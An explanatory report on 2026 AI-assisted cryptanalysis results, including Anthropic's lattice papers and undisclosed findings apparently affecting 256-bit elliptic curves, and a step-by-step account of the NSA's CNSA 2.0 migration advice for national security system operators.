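HAWK was a candidate for a future NIST post-quantum standard, and experts had reviewed it for two years. Birch (2026) recounts in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* that the model worked largely on its own for about 60 hours and found a hidden symmetry they had missed. For the smallest test version, the symmetry cut the work of recovering a secret key from about 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. The attack, previously impractical, now takes a few hours on a single server. HAWK's designers withdrew the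 scheme from NIST's process.

RSA is a much bigger target. In September, Stephen Weis, an engineer at Anthropic, used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to graphics processors (GPUs). He then factored an 896-bit challenge number in ten days, with about 30 GPU-years of computing, according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026). It was the second factoring record in 16 days, but *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) still put 2,048-bit RSA out of reach of ordinary computers. By the usual formula for the best public factoring method, a 2,048-bit key would take roughly 35 billion times as much work, or about a trillion GPU-years.

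That same month, more than two months before the joint statement, researchers published a way to forge RSA signatures without factoring the key. Slashdot's *There's a New Way to Break RSA Encryption* (2026), quoting Ars Technica, reported that the method runs on ordinary computers and needs far less computing than earlier attacks. TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026) reported that it is practical against 1,024-bit keys and lowers the estimated security of 2,048-bit and 4,096-bit keys in some uses.

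In early November, Google DeepMind announced two weaknesses in 1,024-bit RSA. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the company's AI agents, working with human cryptographers, made it easier to forge signatures and to factor keys of that size, but that keys of 2,048 bits or more remained secure. The factoring result concerns attackers who want to break such keys in bulk, according to Digg's (2026) summary of the announcement.

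These findings matter mainly to owners of old equipment, because US government agencies had to stop signing with 1,024-bit keys after 2013. Some old devices still have such keys, so "some cryptography currently in use" could in principle describe them. But DeepMind had already published its work, and Anthropic and OpenAI identified themselves as the source of the secret discoveries.

### Anthropic's lattice papers

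In the second half of November, people on social media claimed that an AI company had broken RSA. Elon Musk repeated the rumor, and by the morning of November 30 Germany's federal cybersecurity agency was reviewing claims about 2,048-bit keys, according to *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026). The theoretical computer scientist Aaronson had heard rumors he trusted, and he wrote on November 27 that the breakthrough he had specific information about would bring no "imminent danger for any currently deployed cryptosystems", according to the web page *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (America 2.0, 2026).

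On November 30, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. An internal research version of Claude had found the results. According to *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026), one paper describes how a quantum computer could attack lattice systems, and the other three support their security. Anthropic had shown the work two weeks earlier to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 cryptographers. CIRG published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) on the same day as the papers.

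The attack works only on structured lattices. The numbers in the error-laden equations behind a lattice system form a large table. In an unstructured system, the whole table is random. To make ML-KEM faster and more compact, its designers built the table from 256-by-256 blocks in which one row determines all the others. The smallest version's table has 262,144 numbers (512 by 512), but only 1,024 of them are independent. Cryptographers had worried for years that an attacker might be able to exploit this regularity.

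Anthropic's attack exploits it. CIRG calls the attack "quasi-polynomial", which describes how fast the work grows as the blocks get wider. For blocks of width *n*, the work grows roughly like 2ⁿ in an exponential attack and roughly like *n* raised to the power log *n* in a quasi-polynomial one, where log *n* is the number of doublings needed to get from 1 to *n*. With *n* = 256 there are eight doublings, and 256⁸ is 2⁶⁴.

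An attack that took 2⁶⁴ steps would be a disaster for ML-KEM, but the simple formula leaves out a multiplier in the exponent. A multiplier of 16, for example, would turn 2⁶⁴ into 2¹⁰²⁴. CIRG's members estimated how many operations the attack would really need, and found that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The smallest ML-KEM was designed to be about as hard to break as AES with a 128-bit key, which takes around 2¹²⁸ operations. The new attack is therefore vastly slower than earlier attacks, which were also impractical.

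The result means that if someone enlarged the blocks to make these systems safer, security against quantum computers would grow much more slowly than cryptographers had believed. The stronger versions of the existing standards instead use more blocks of the same width, and the speedup doesn't apply to adding blocks. CIRG expects someone to improve the attack soon, but doesn't know whether any improvement will make the standards themselves easier to break.

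Anthropic also found no better way to attack lattice systems with ordinary computers, and CIRG considers Anthropic's other papers meaningful evidence for *unstructured* lattices, which make systems slower. Other recent work had produced slightly faster attacks on structured lattices with ordinary computers. That work relies on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a well-known conjecture about the minimum time needed to solve certain logic puzzles. Neither line of work threatens a real key yet, but both concern the structure that makes the new standards efficient.

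CIRG recommended continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, since a quantum computer would need far fewer resources to break the systems being replaced. It advised choosing the highest security level an application can support and combining schemes that rely on different mathematics. It also urged NIST to standardize more alternatives, even if they are less efficient. Anthropic accepted that the results had no practical consequences for existing systems, but said they "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices", as quoted in ABC News' *'Do not ignore this'* (2026).

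Other specialists agreed. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, wrote that the new quantum algorithms "do not break lattice-based cryptography." Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organizations to keep to their existing migration schedules, according to Woollacott (2026), in *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*. Woollacott's report appeared on December 2, hours before the NSA told operators of national security systems to speed up, so many readers understandably assumed that the NSA was contradicting the NCSC about the same papers.

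### What the companies kept secret

The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, cleared up that confusion the next day. He told journalists about a separate discovery, saying "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid." He said it affected different algorithms, which people already use, and that the lattice work was not comparable (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

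Whitehouse would not name the algorithms or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer. The NCSC had learned of the discovery from the US through classified channels, so its confirmation isn't fully independent. But he vouched for the result in his own words, more directly than the US agencies had. It isn't publicly known whether British mathematicians checked the result or relied on American ones.

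Whitehouse also gave the closest thing to an official hint about the resources an attack would need. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the weakness, which would remain "the domain of national security", and he told the public not to worry about their bank accounts. This suggests that the attack is beyond criminals' means but that a well-funded government might eventually be able to carry it out. He may also have been thinking about who knows the method, since criminals could not use even an attack that needed few resources unless someone leaked or rediscovered it.

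Anthropic and OpenAI published their joint account on December 5. They supported the call to migrate, saying the new standards use different mathematical principles "that do not share the same weaknesses". They had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and were adding safeguards to keep their commercial and internal models from helping anyone develop new attacks on common encryption.

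The companies also defended their search for weaknesses. They argued that cryptographers come to trust a system after repeated attempts to break it fail, and that finding a flaw early gives defenders time to act. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had written that week that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

The companies' plans for their own systems are some evidence of severity, because they know what the attack requires. They had expected to finish migrating in several years, but moved the deadline to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. Bringing such an expensive project forward by years suggests that they had seen more than a trivial loss of security, but they would hardly allow themselves six months if they expected thieves to read their traffic within days. Both companies also have reputations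 to protect and had just endorsed the government's advice, so their schedules probably reflect more than the mathematics. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, likewise concluded that no cryptographic apocalypse was imminent.

### Evidence on the affected algorithms

The official texts don't name the affected algorithms, but the agencies and the companies both recommend switching to post-quantum algorithms, which replace public-key systems. Switching would not fix a flaw in AES, so the weaknesses are almost certainly in older public-key cryptography. The candidates are RSA, elliptic curves, and the original Diffie–Hellman key exchange, which works like the elliptic-curve version but uses whole numbers instead of points. Soghoian reports that NIST wrote on December 3 that it was reassessing whether its "quantum-vulnerable"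 standards were still adequate. That term covers the same three families.

No official has said whether the attack is classical or quantum. Valsorda inferred that it is classical, because a better quantum algorithm would not be a significant threat without a big advance in quantum hardware, and the NSA mentioned no such advance. This argument is a little too strong. In 2025 Craig Gidney, a researcher at Google, used better methods alone to cut the estimated size of a quantum computer that could break 2,048-bit RSA from 20 million qubits to under a million. Planners took notice, although nobody had built such a machine.

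Other wording supports Valsorda's conclusion better. The NSA listed the new threat separately from quantum computing, which would be an odd way to describe a faster quantum attack. Anthropic and OpenAI described weaknesses that researchers had recently found in the underlying mathematics, whereas these systems' vulnerability to quantum computers has been known since 1994. Both texts read more naturally as descriptions of a classical attack.

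The best evidence on RSA is a December 3 Financial Times report that the findings did not compromise RSA-2048, according to bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026). The newspaper cited two people familiar with the matter, but both are anonymous and may have wanted to calm the public. The rumors had made RSA-2048 the most feared target, and Bitcoin had fallen by about 15% that day. Bitcoin's owners authorize payments with elliptic-curve signatures rather than RSA, so the report should not have reassured them much.

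Whitehouse's remarks do not officially confirm the Financial Times report, and they do not rule out RSA. bloomingbit mentions RSA-2048 and, in the next sentence, quotes him as saying that the research involved "other" algorithms in use, which sounds like algorithms other than RSA. In Martin's fuller account, however, Whitehouse was contrasting the secret discovery with Anthropic's lattice papers.

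The evidence for P-256 specifically is weaker. Soghoian reports that Schneier edited his December 3 post to say that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken. Schneier added that cryptographers mean something different by "broken" than most people do. He has good contacts and a reputation to lose, but he did not say how the source knew. Valsorda had published his own suspicion about P-256 a day earlier, and cryptographers were discussing it widely, so Schneier's source could have been repeating it.

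Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, knew more than most, but what he wrote was vague. Tsai reproduces his advice to assume that the problem affects both RSA and elliptic curves. This was a sensible planning rule, since a quantum computer would break both and the same upgrade replaces both. Someone bound to secrecy would also have good reason to name both, to avoid revealing which one the companies had weakened. His advice therefore doesn't contradict the Financial Times.

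According to bloomingbit, Prince also replied to a question on X about whether RSA-2048 had been broken. He wrote, "There are things worse than that," and then deleted the post. He could have meant a break of Curve25519, which might well be worse because browsers rely on it far more than on RSA to keep sessions private. He could also have meant many other things, and a deleted reply is poor evidence for any of them.

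### The dispute over the NSA's list

Valsorda based his conclusion about 256-bit curves mainly on the NSA advisory, the technical guidance published with the agency's December 2 release. Among other steps, the NSA told operators to list the algorithms their systems use and check for any that are not on either of its two approved lists. The older list, CNSA 1.0, contains conventional algorithms such as the curve P-384 and RSA with keys of at least 3,072 bits. The newer list, CNSA 2.0, contains their post-quantum replacements.

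The NSA's examples of unapproved algorithms include EdDSA signatures and elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521, which rules out P-256. The most common form of EdDSA, Ed25519, uses Curve25519. The examples do not include RSA. Valsorda concluded that P-256 and Curve25519 are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought".

Hurst was less confident about what the same list implied, and said the public wording wasn't enough to tell whether Valsorda was right. The NSA's earlier guidance already required P-384, or RSA with at least 3,072 bits, so he would expect those choices in the advisory "with or without a new attack". Matishak and Martin similarly pointed out that the NSA did not call the listed algorithms broken or weakened, and that it had approved none of them for national security systems.

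Hurst's objection is strong, but it applies to some of Valsorda's clues more than to others.

| Clue in the NSA advisory | Does older policy explain it? | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| P-256 is outside the approved lists | Yes, CNSA 1.0 already excluded it | Very little |
| EdDSA is outside them too | Yes, neither list includes it | Very little |
| The NSA names pairing-based cryptography | Only in part: neither list includes it, but the NSA chose to name it | Weak support for a problem with 256-bit curves |
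| 2,048-bit RSA gets an exception for old systems, P-256 gets none | No, CNSA 1.0 requires at least 3,072 bits | Some support for the same view |
| The NSA accepts a common hybrid that includes Curve25519 | No, it had discouraged hybrids | Hurry, but no particular algorithm |

The NSA has excluded P-256 since 2015, when it stopped recommending the curve for new systems. Cryptographers speculated then, too, that the agency had found a secret attack, but eleven years later nobody has shown that it had. The agency's lists may therefore be a poor guide to which attacks it knows about.

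EdDSA fits Valsorda's theory less well than he suggests. He describes Ed25519 as the only version in NIST's specifications, but NIST's signature standard also includes Ed448, which uses a much larger curve. If the NSA were warning only about small curves, it would have had no reason to reject all of EdDSA. Older policy easily explains the rejection, because the NSA had never approved any version of EdDSA.

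The exception for RSA is harder to explain away. The NSA recommended 3,072-bit RSA or P-384 for new root certificates, which sit at the top of a chain of trust, and added in a footnote that old systems may need 2,048-bit RSA. Both 2,048-bit RSA and P-256 break the CNSA 1.0 rules, and by public estimates 2,048-bit RSA is the weaker of the two. If the NSA trusted those estimates and wanted to allow one older algorithm for a while, it would probably have chosen P-256. Its choice makes more sense if it knew something about P-256 that the public didn't.

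But the NSA may have made no exception for P-256 simply because few operators would have needed one. The footnote covers old systems, and old root certificates use RSA far more often than P-256.

Pairing-based cryptography is the strangest entry in a short list of examples for military and intelligence systems, because it is common in cryptocurrency but rare elsewhere. A pairing combines two points on special elliptic curves, and engineers use it for features such as merging thousands of signatures into one. Valsorda notes that most pairing systems use groups of about 256 bits, so a new attack on groups of that size would affect them too.

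But work published in 2016 had already lowered the estimated security of a popular 256-bit pairing curve from 128 bits to roughly 100, using a weakness that P-256 and Curve25519 do not share. Some government communications also use pairings, as in a British standard for encrypted phone calls. The NSA could have had either fact in mind.

The NSA told operators who need a hybrid to follow an internet standard that, according to Valsorda, permits the popular combination of Curve25519 and ML-KEM. This is weak evidence that the agency still trusts Curve25519, because a hybrid stays secure as long as ML-KEM does, even if Curve25519 fails. The change probably shows only that the NSA wants people to move quickly with software they already have, which is how Valsorda interprets it.

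On December 2, Valsorda inferred that ML-KEM and ML-DSA were unaffected, and the companies confirmed it three days later. He also noticed that the NSA had not singled out RSA, and the Financial Times then reported that RSA-2048 was intact. If the weakness is in older public-key cryptography but doesn't affect RSA-2048, elliptic curves are the main candidate left, because few modern systems still use the original Diffie–Hellman exchange. A problem with 256-bit curves is therefore more likely than not. This conclusion depends more on elimination than on the NSA's list, and it would be much weaker if the Financial Times were wrong.

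### What "broken" could mean for a 256-bit curve

A 256-bit curve has about 2²⁵⁶ points. The best general attack known works by finding a point where two random paths meet, which takes about the square root of the number of points, or 2¹²⁸ steps. A machine doing 10¹⁸ steps a second would need about 11 trillion years.

The same machine would still need about 40,000 years to find one key with a hypothetical attack of 2¹⁰⁰ steps, but it would need only about two weeks with an attack of 2⁸⁰ steps. Schneier's source could have used "broken" in either case, so even if the source is right, the practical danger could be anywhere from negligible to serious.

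How long an attack takes also depends on the speed of the machine. A step on an elliptic curve takes many basic operations, so today's largest supercomputers would manage far fewer than 10¹⁸ steps a second. Purpose-built chips could be much faster. By 2025, Bitcoin miners were together computing about 10²¹ hashes a second on chips that only compute hashes. A step on a curve is much more complex than a hash, so that rate would be harder to reach, but a government that reached it would need about 20 minutes for the 2⁸⁰ attack and 40 years for the 2¹⁰⁰ attack.

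A general attack could also break P-256 and leave P-384 usable, as the NSA's advice would then imply. Attacking a curve of *n* bits now takes about 2ⁿᐟ² steps. If a new method needed only 2ⁿᐟ³, the work for P-256 would drop to about 2⁸⁵ steps, or a year and a half on the machine doing 10¹⁸ steps a second. The work for P-384 would drop from 2¹⁹² to 2¹²⁸, the same as P-256 requires now. Operators could then use P-384 for a few years while they installed post-quantum signatures, but they would be relying on nobody improving the method again.

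All of these attacks are hypothetical, and no real figure is public. Whitehouse's remark about "the domain of national security" would fit an attack that takes about 2⁸⁰ operations better than one that takes about 2¹⁰⁰, which even most governments could not carry out. But he may have chosen his words as carefully as the US agencies did, and he could have said the same about a much slower attack if he expected the method to improve.

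## What does the NSA tell operators of the most sensitive systems to do?

In its December 2 release, the NSA told the owners, operators and vendors of national security systems to prioritize CNSA 2.0, its list of post-quantum algorithms. It published an advisory with practical instructions alongside the release, which R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026) summarizes as six tasks for operators: inventory their cryptography, drop weak options from encrypted connections, set up new certificate authorities, reissue certificates and re-sign software, update firmware, and triage and monitor whatever they cannot fix. Operators can change some settings immediately, but the think tank expects the whole list to take months or years.

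### What binds these operators

Much of what the NSA now "advises" was already compulsory. The Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, specifies in its Policy 15 which public algorithms these systems may use. Under its Policy 11, agencies may buy only commercial security products that have passed an NSA-run validation program. NSA's *The Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 and Quantum Computing FAQ* (2024) also describes a duty to report quantum-vulnerable systems every year. The officials who approve a system for use must tell the NSA if it deviates from CNSA 2.0. (The government's high-grade encryption devices follow separate guidance.)

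Vendors face commercial pressure instead. A company can keep selling older cryptography to banks, but an agency may not protect a national security system with a product that lacks CNSA 2.0 unless the NSA has said otherwise in writing. That rule takes effect for most new purchases on January 1, 2027.

Some of the cryptography that operators are now looking for should already be gone. When the committee last updated Policy 15, it revoked eight years of waivers. It gave systems that did not meet the older list, CNSA 1.0, six months to comply with the new list or 90 days to request a new waiver. Those periods ended well before December 2026, so a national security system that still uses P-256 today probably either has a waiver or violates the policy.

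Agencies often miss deadlines, though. Hurst recalls that the White House budget office gave agencies until December 2009 to adopt DNSSEC, which adds signatures to the internet's address records. Nearly 17 years later, NIST's public scans still find federal domains without DNSSEC.

### The two lists of algorithms

The encyclopedia entry *Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite* sets out the conventional algorithms in CNSA 1.0. CNSA 2.0 replaces all the public-key ones. The sizes below are for keys and signatures without packaging.

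| Job | CNSA 1.0 | CNSA 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Key exchange | Elliptic-curve exchange on P-384 (97 bytes each way), or Diffie–Hellman or RSA with at least 3,072 bits (384 bytes or more) | ML-KEM-1024 (1,568 bytes each way) |
| Signatures in general | P-384 (97-byte key, 96-byte signature) or RSA with at least 3,072 bits (384 bytes or more for each) | ML-DSA-87 (2,592-byte key, 4,627-byte signature) |
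| Firmware and software signatures | Same as above | LMS (48-byte key, 780- to 5,436-byte signature in the NSA's preferred version), XMSS (52- or 68-byte key, 1,492- to 2,820-byte signature) or ML-DSA-87 |
| Encrypting data | AES with 256-bit keys | Same |
| Hashing (computing a short fingerprint of a file) | SHA-384 (48 bytes) | SHA-384 or SHA-512 (48 or 64 bytes) |

ML-KEM-1024 and ML-DSA-87 are the largest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, and the NSA requires them at every level of classification. The NSA is keeping AES and SHA-384 because quantum computers threaten them much less.

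The NSA kept the list short because every extra algorithm makes it harder for products to work together. It has not approved SLH-DSA, NIST's hash-based standard, for any use in these systems. Stern (2026), who leads the NSA's work on quantum resistance, wrote in conference slides in March that the agency expected no major revisions.

CNSA 2.0's two general-purpose public-key algorithms depend on structured lattices, so one mathematical advance could weaken both. After Anthropic's lattice papers, the CIRG panel of cryptographers recommended combining schemes that rely on different mathematics. CNSA 2.0 offers an alternative to lattices only for signing firmware and software, where operators can use LMS or XMSS.

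### Step 1: Inventory

The NSA tells operators to record which algorithms each system uses for key exchange, signatures and certificates. They should check particularly for algorithms on neither of the NSA's lists, such as EdDSA and most elliptic curves.

The NSA's examples do not include RSA keys shorter than 3,072 bits, although CNSA 1.0 excludes those too. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, calls the omission odd. An operator who searches only for the examples will miss every 2,048-bit RSA key. It is safer to record everything and compare the result with the lists.

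A network scan is a good start, because a server reveals its certificate and its preferred key exchange to anyone who connects. A scan won't find a backup system that connects once a month, or the key a router uses to check its own firmware. For firmware, the operator usually has to ask the vendor, who may have bought the chip from another company and not know either.

If the inventory doesn't record, for example, that a door controller trusts the old certificate authority, nobody will update the controller, and it will stop working when someone removes that authority.

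### Step 2: TLS settings

Otto reports that the NSA wants services to use Transport Layer Security (TLS) 1.3, the current version of the protocol, with approved settings. Browsers and some virtual private networks (VPNs) use TLS to agree on a key and check a certificate. When a connection begins, the client lists the protocol versions and algorithms it supports and the server picks from that list, so an operator can rule out a weak algorithm by changing what the server accepts.

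This is usually the quickest step if the software on both sides is recent. The two machines generate new key-exchange values for every session, so the operator can switch to ML-KEM without replacing any certificates. From then on, someone who records the traffic needs to break ML-KEM to read it. The change does not protect sessions already recorded. It also does not stop impostors, because the server still proves its identity with its old signature key.

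In 2024, the NSA advised operators to configure systems first to prefer the new algorithms and later to accept only those. During the first stage, an old laptop can still connect with an old key exchange, and its user will see no difference. If the operator skips that stage, the laptop can't connect.

Larger messages can also cause failures. An ordinary network packet carries about 1,460 bytes of data, and a client's first TLS message used to fit in one. With ML-KEM-1024, the key alone is larger than that, so the message arrives in two or more packets. Some older firewalls and monitoring devices weren't built to handle this and drop the connection.

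#### Hybrid key exchange

In the advisory, the NSA tells operators who need a hybrid key exchange to configure it according to RFC 10024, an internet standard. In that standard, Kwiatkowski, Kampanakis and colleagues, in *Post-Quantum Traditional (PQ/T) Hybrid Key Agreement Mechanisms for TLS 1.3*, define three combinations:

| Combination | Client sends | Server sends |
|---|---|---|
| Curve25519 with ML-KEM-768 | 1,216 bytes | 1,120 bytes |
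| P-256 with ML-KEM-768 | 1,249 bytes | 1,153 bytes |
| P-384 with ML-KEM-1024 | 1,665 bytes | 1,665 bytes |

In each case, both machines join the secrets from the two exchanges end to end and derive the session key from the whole string.

Valsorda takes the NSA's sentence as permission to use the first combination, which is the most widely available. That reading may well be right, but only the third combination uses algorithms from the NSA's lists. The NSA says in a footnote, which Valsorda quotes, that CNSA 2.0 is the specific guidance for national security systems. A cautious operator of such a system would choose P-384 with ML-KEM-1024 wherever the software supports it.

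The third combination also lets an agency pair an already certified P-384 implementation with an uncertified ML-KEM one. This helps because NIST requires government cryptography to run on tested and certified software or hardware, and R Street Institute reports that only 16 post-quantum implementations had the current certification in September. NIST's rules allow a combined key if the *first* of the two secrets comes from a certified implementation, and Kwiatkowski and colleagues put the P-384 secret first. But a product for national security systems still has to pass the NSA's own validation program.

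Two years earlier, the NSA had told operators not to use hybrids on mission systems unless it specifically recommended one. It argued that hybrids complicate software, require both sides to support the same combination, and force a second migration later to remove the older half. It added that security products fail more often through programming or configuration errors than through broken algorithms, so extra complexity can reduce security.

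That argument made sense when operators could expect products to switch directly to ML-KEM. By December 2026, browsers and servers already had hybrids, so the quickest way for many operators to get ML-KEM was to use it combined with an older algorithm.

Valsorda somewhat overstates the change when he writes that the new sentence goes against all the NSA's previous recommendations. The agency had already written that product availability and interoperability might lead to hybrids, and it had planned one itself for IPsec, the other main family of VPN protocols. The first messages in IPsec's key-exchange protocol are unencrypted and cause trouble if they are too large, so ML-KEM-1024 does not fit there. The NSA planned to run a small conventional exchange first, then send the large ML-KEM messages inside the encryption it creates. RFC 10024 covers only TLS 1.3, and Kwiatkowski and colleagues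 warn against assuming that the same construction is secure in other protocols.

### Step 3: New certificate authorities

A certificate authority signs certificates that show which keys belong to which machines. Agencies often run their own. The authority's most important key is its root key, and each laptop and server keeps the matching root certificate in its list of trusted roots. Staff usually use the root key to sign a certificate for an *issuing* authority, which signs the everyday certificates, so that they can keep the root key offline.

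An operator who sets up a new root generates its key inside a protected device, signs a certificate for a new issuing authority, and installs the new root on every machine that will need it. With ML-DSA-87, all of this requires new equipment or software, and the machines that check the certificates must also support the algorithm. The detailed rules for such certificates in national security systems are in the CNSA 2.0 certificate profile, which the IETF, an internet standards body, still listed as a draft in July 2026.

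The NSA lets operators who can't use ML-DSA yet use RSA-3072 or P-384 as stopgaps for new roots, and RSA-2048 for some older systems. Valsorda ranks these options, with ML-DSA first if possible, then RSA-3072 or P-384, and RSA-2048 only if nothing else works.

By public estimates, RSA-3072 has about 128 bits of security against ordinary computers and P-384 about 192, but a large quantum computer would break both. The NSA says larger RSA or elliptic-curve keys do not address the quantum threat, and Regenscheid (2026), in slides for NIST, also lists RSA and elliptic-curve signatures as threatened.

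Longer keys add little work for Shor's algorithm. In 2017, Martin Roetteler and colleagues at Microsoft estimated that breaking P-256 would take 2,330 error-corrected qubits and breaking P-384 would take 3,484. Moving from P-256 to P-384 multiplies an ordinary computer's work by 2⁶⁴, but by these estimates a quantum computer would need only about 50% more qubits. Later estimates are lower but show the same pattern.

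If the secret discoveries concern 256-bit curves, as seems likely, a stopgap could still give operators several more years. RSA-3072 may be safer than P-384, despite its lower rating, because someone who improves an attack on small curves might extend it to larger ones. However, signing with RSA-3072 is slower. Either choice requires a second migration later, and Garrett advises organizations that are changing their certificates anyway to move to ML-DSA now.

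Hurst points out that every machine that still trusts the old root stays exposed, even if it also trusts the replacement. Suppose a laptop trusts both the old P-256 root and the new ML-DSA one. An attacker who can forge P-256 signatures can sign a certificate for the agency's mail server in the old root's name, and the laptop will accept it. The operator protects each machine only by removing the old root from it. Removing it too early locks out services that still have old certificates.

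### Step 4: Reissued certificates and re-signed software

Once the new authority exists, each server generates a new key pair, sends the public key to the authority and installs the certificate it gets back. R Street Institute notes that operators can't do this before finishing step 3. They can work through their servers gradually if each client already trusts the new root.

Operators should automate the work if possible. A person can replace ten certificates by hand but will make mistakes replacing ten thousand, and a wrong certificate takes a service offline just as an attack would. The R Street Institute warns that operators will cause outages if they read "immediate" as an order to finish immediately.

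Software is harder because computers continue to check old signatures. A computer may check the signature on an installer from 2022 each time someone runs it. The operator has to find the old programs still in use, get each one signed again with the new key, and only then tell computers to stop trusting the old key. While computers still trust the old key, an attacker who can forge its signatures doesn't need to forge the new key's.

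The vendor also has to deliver the new verification key while the old signature algorithm is still trustworthy. A computer receives the new key in an update, and it accepts the update only if the signature made with the old algorithm is valid. Once there is a practical attack on that algorithm, the computer can't distinguish the vendor's update from a forged one. For signatures, this may be the best reason to start before anyone knows how severe the discoveries are.

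### Step 5: Firmware

A device's firmware starts before its operating system, and many devices check the firmware's signature each time they start or install an update. In 2024 the NSA recommended LMS and XMSS for these signatures because certified versions were already on sale and the agency didn't want to wait for ML-DSA. It prefers LMS of the two.

LMS relies only on hash functions, which turn a file into a short fingerprint that nobody knows how to work backward from. It works as follows:

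1. The vendor generates a large number of one-time signing keys, for example 32,768, and computes a fingerprint of each.
2. It combines the fingerprints in pairs to get 16,384 new ones, combines those in pairs again, and continues until one is left. This last fingerprint is the core of the public key, and the device stores it.
3. To sign an update, the vendor uses one of the one-time keys. It attaches the 15 other fingerprints that a device needs to recompute the last one.
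4. The device recomputes the last fingerprint and compares it with the one it has stored.

This suits firmware, because a vendor signs only a few updates a year and devices need only simple code to check them. Reusing a one-time key is dangerous because each signature reveals part of it, and signatures on two different files may reveal enough to forge a third. A vendor who restores last month's backup could make used keys available again without noticing. The NSA therefore wants signers to track used keys inside protected hardware and to design backups that can't restore a used key. A vendor who can't manage this, or who needs more signatures than one LMS key allows, can use ML-DSA-87 instead.

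The device's hardware may prevent the change. In many designs, the hardware root of trust consists of the first code that runs, which is in read-only memory on the chip, and a fingerprint of the vendor's public key, which the factory burns once into fuses. A device with spare fuses can accept a second key, but if its read-only code can check only RSA signatures, the second key must also be an RSA key.

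Vendors can sometimes partly work around this with a small loader. The fixed code checks the loader with RSA, and the loader checks the rest of the firmware with LMS. But an attacker who can forge RSA signatures can replace the loader with one that checks nothing, so the device is still only as secure as RSA.

### Step 6: Triage and monitoring

The NSA tells operators to sort any equipment that is left over and watch it closely. A sensible ranking would be based on how long the data must stay secret, whether outsiders can reach the device, and what an attacker could do with a forged signature. For example, a radio that carries war plans would rank above a weather sensor on an isolated network, which can wait.

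One temporary remedy is to send the old device's traffic through a newer encrypted tunnel. Another is a pre-shared key, a secret that staff install on both machines in advance and that the machines mix into the session key. An eavesdropper who breaks the public-key exchange still doesn't have the pre-shared key. In 2024 the NSA considered pre-shared keys a better short-term protection than post-quantum software that had not passed validation. But distributing the keys and keeping them safe is hard with thousands of devices. The Pentagon has also ordered its organizations to phase out pre-shared keys by the end of 2030, according to Mondaq's *Migrating from traditional algorithms to post quantum cryptography*.

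In some cases an old algorithm with hardware protection may be safer than a new one without it. Many computers keep their private keys in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip designed to prevent software from copying them. Garrett writes that most TPMs more than a couple of years old support only RSA-2048 and P-256, and that they sign much more slowly with RSA. Extracting a key from such a chip might cost tens of thousands of dollars at most. If breaking P-256 costs more than that, a P-256 key in the chip is still safer than an ML-DSA key on a disk, where malware could copy it for almost nothing. Garrett can't tell which is safer, because the cost of breaking P-256 is secret.

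Monitoring is of limited help. Someone who records traffic leaves no trace, and a forged signature passes the same check as a real one, so the device's log will show a normal login or update. An operator can still detect some forgeries by comparing the certificates on the network with the certificate authority's record of every certificate it has issued. A certificate missing from that record is almost certainly forged. Operators can check firmware the same way if the vendor publishes a fingerprint of each genuine release.

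Under the rules the NSA described in 2024, a system with leftover equipment also stays in the annual reports as long as any part of it is vulnerable to quantum computers.

### Why firmware comes first in purchasing

The advisory puts firmware fifth, but the NSA release lists quantum-resistant firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust as the second priority, right after the inventory. The advisory starts with changes an operator can make quickly on equipment it already owns. The NSA release's order suits a buyer, who should start with the features that can't be changed later.

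Operators can correct a server's TLS settings within months, but a device built with read-only code that supports only RSA will keep that code until someone scraps it. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*, highlights the same warning that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later.

The NSA had already said much the same in its 2024 FAQ, where it wrote that firmware algorithms are often locked in for the life of a system, and that even a flexible system may need a quantum-resistant root of trust years before the rest of its upgrade. In an NSA article in October, however, Stern said that quantum-resistant algorithms can often run on existing hardware. Both points can be true because a software update can let an ordinary processor run ML-KEM but can't rewrite read-only code.

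Hurst suggests asking vendors to demonstrate how they would change the algorithm that checks a device's firmware. If the change would require replacing the circuit board, the buyer can still choose another product. Hurst also thinks technical staff can show the public advisory to a purchasing department that asks why the requirement belongs in the contract.

The NSA also asks for spare processing power and memory, so that a later update can add algorithms nobody has chosen yet. For example, a device with 4 kilobytes set aside for a signature could hold an LMS signature under most settings of the NSA's preferred version, but not a 4,627-byte ML-DSA-87 signature.

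### An example: one VPN gateway

Suppose an agency has a VPN gateway that lets 3,000 staff laptops reach an internal network over TLS. The gateway's certificate, the agency's own authority that issued it, and the root above that authority all use P-256. The manufacturer signs the gateway's firmware with RSA-2048.

**Inventory.** The agency's scan shows the P-256 certificate and key exchange right away. The firmware key isn't in the scan or the NSA's examples, and the agency learns about it only by asking the manufacturer. The agency also finds that 200 of the laptops can't use TLS 1.3.

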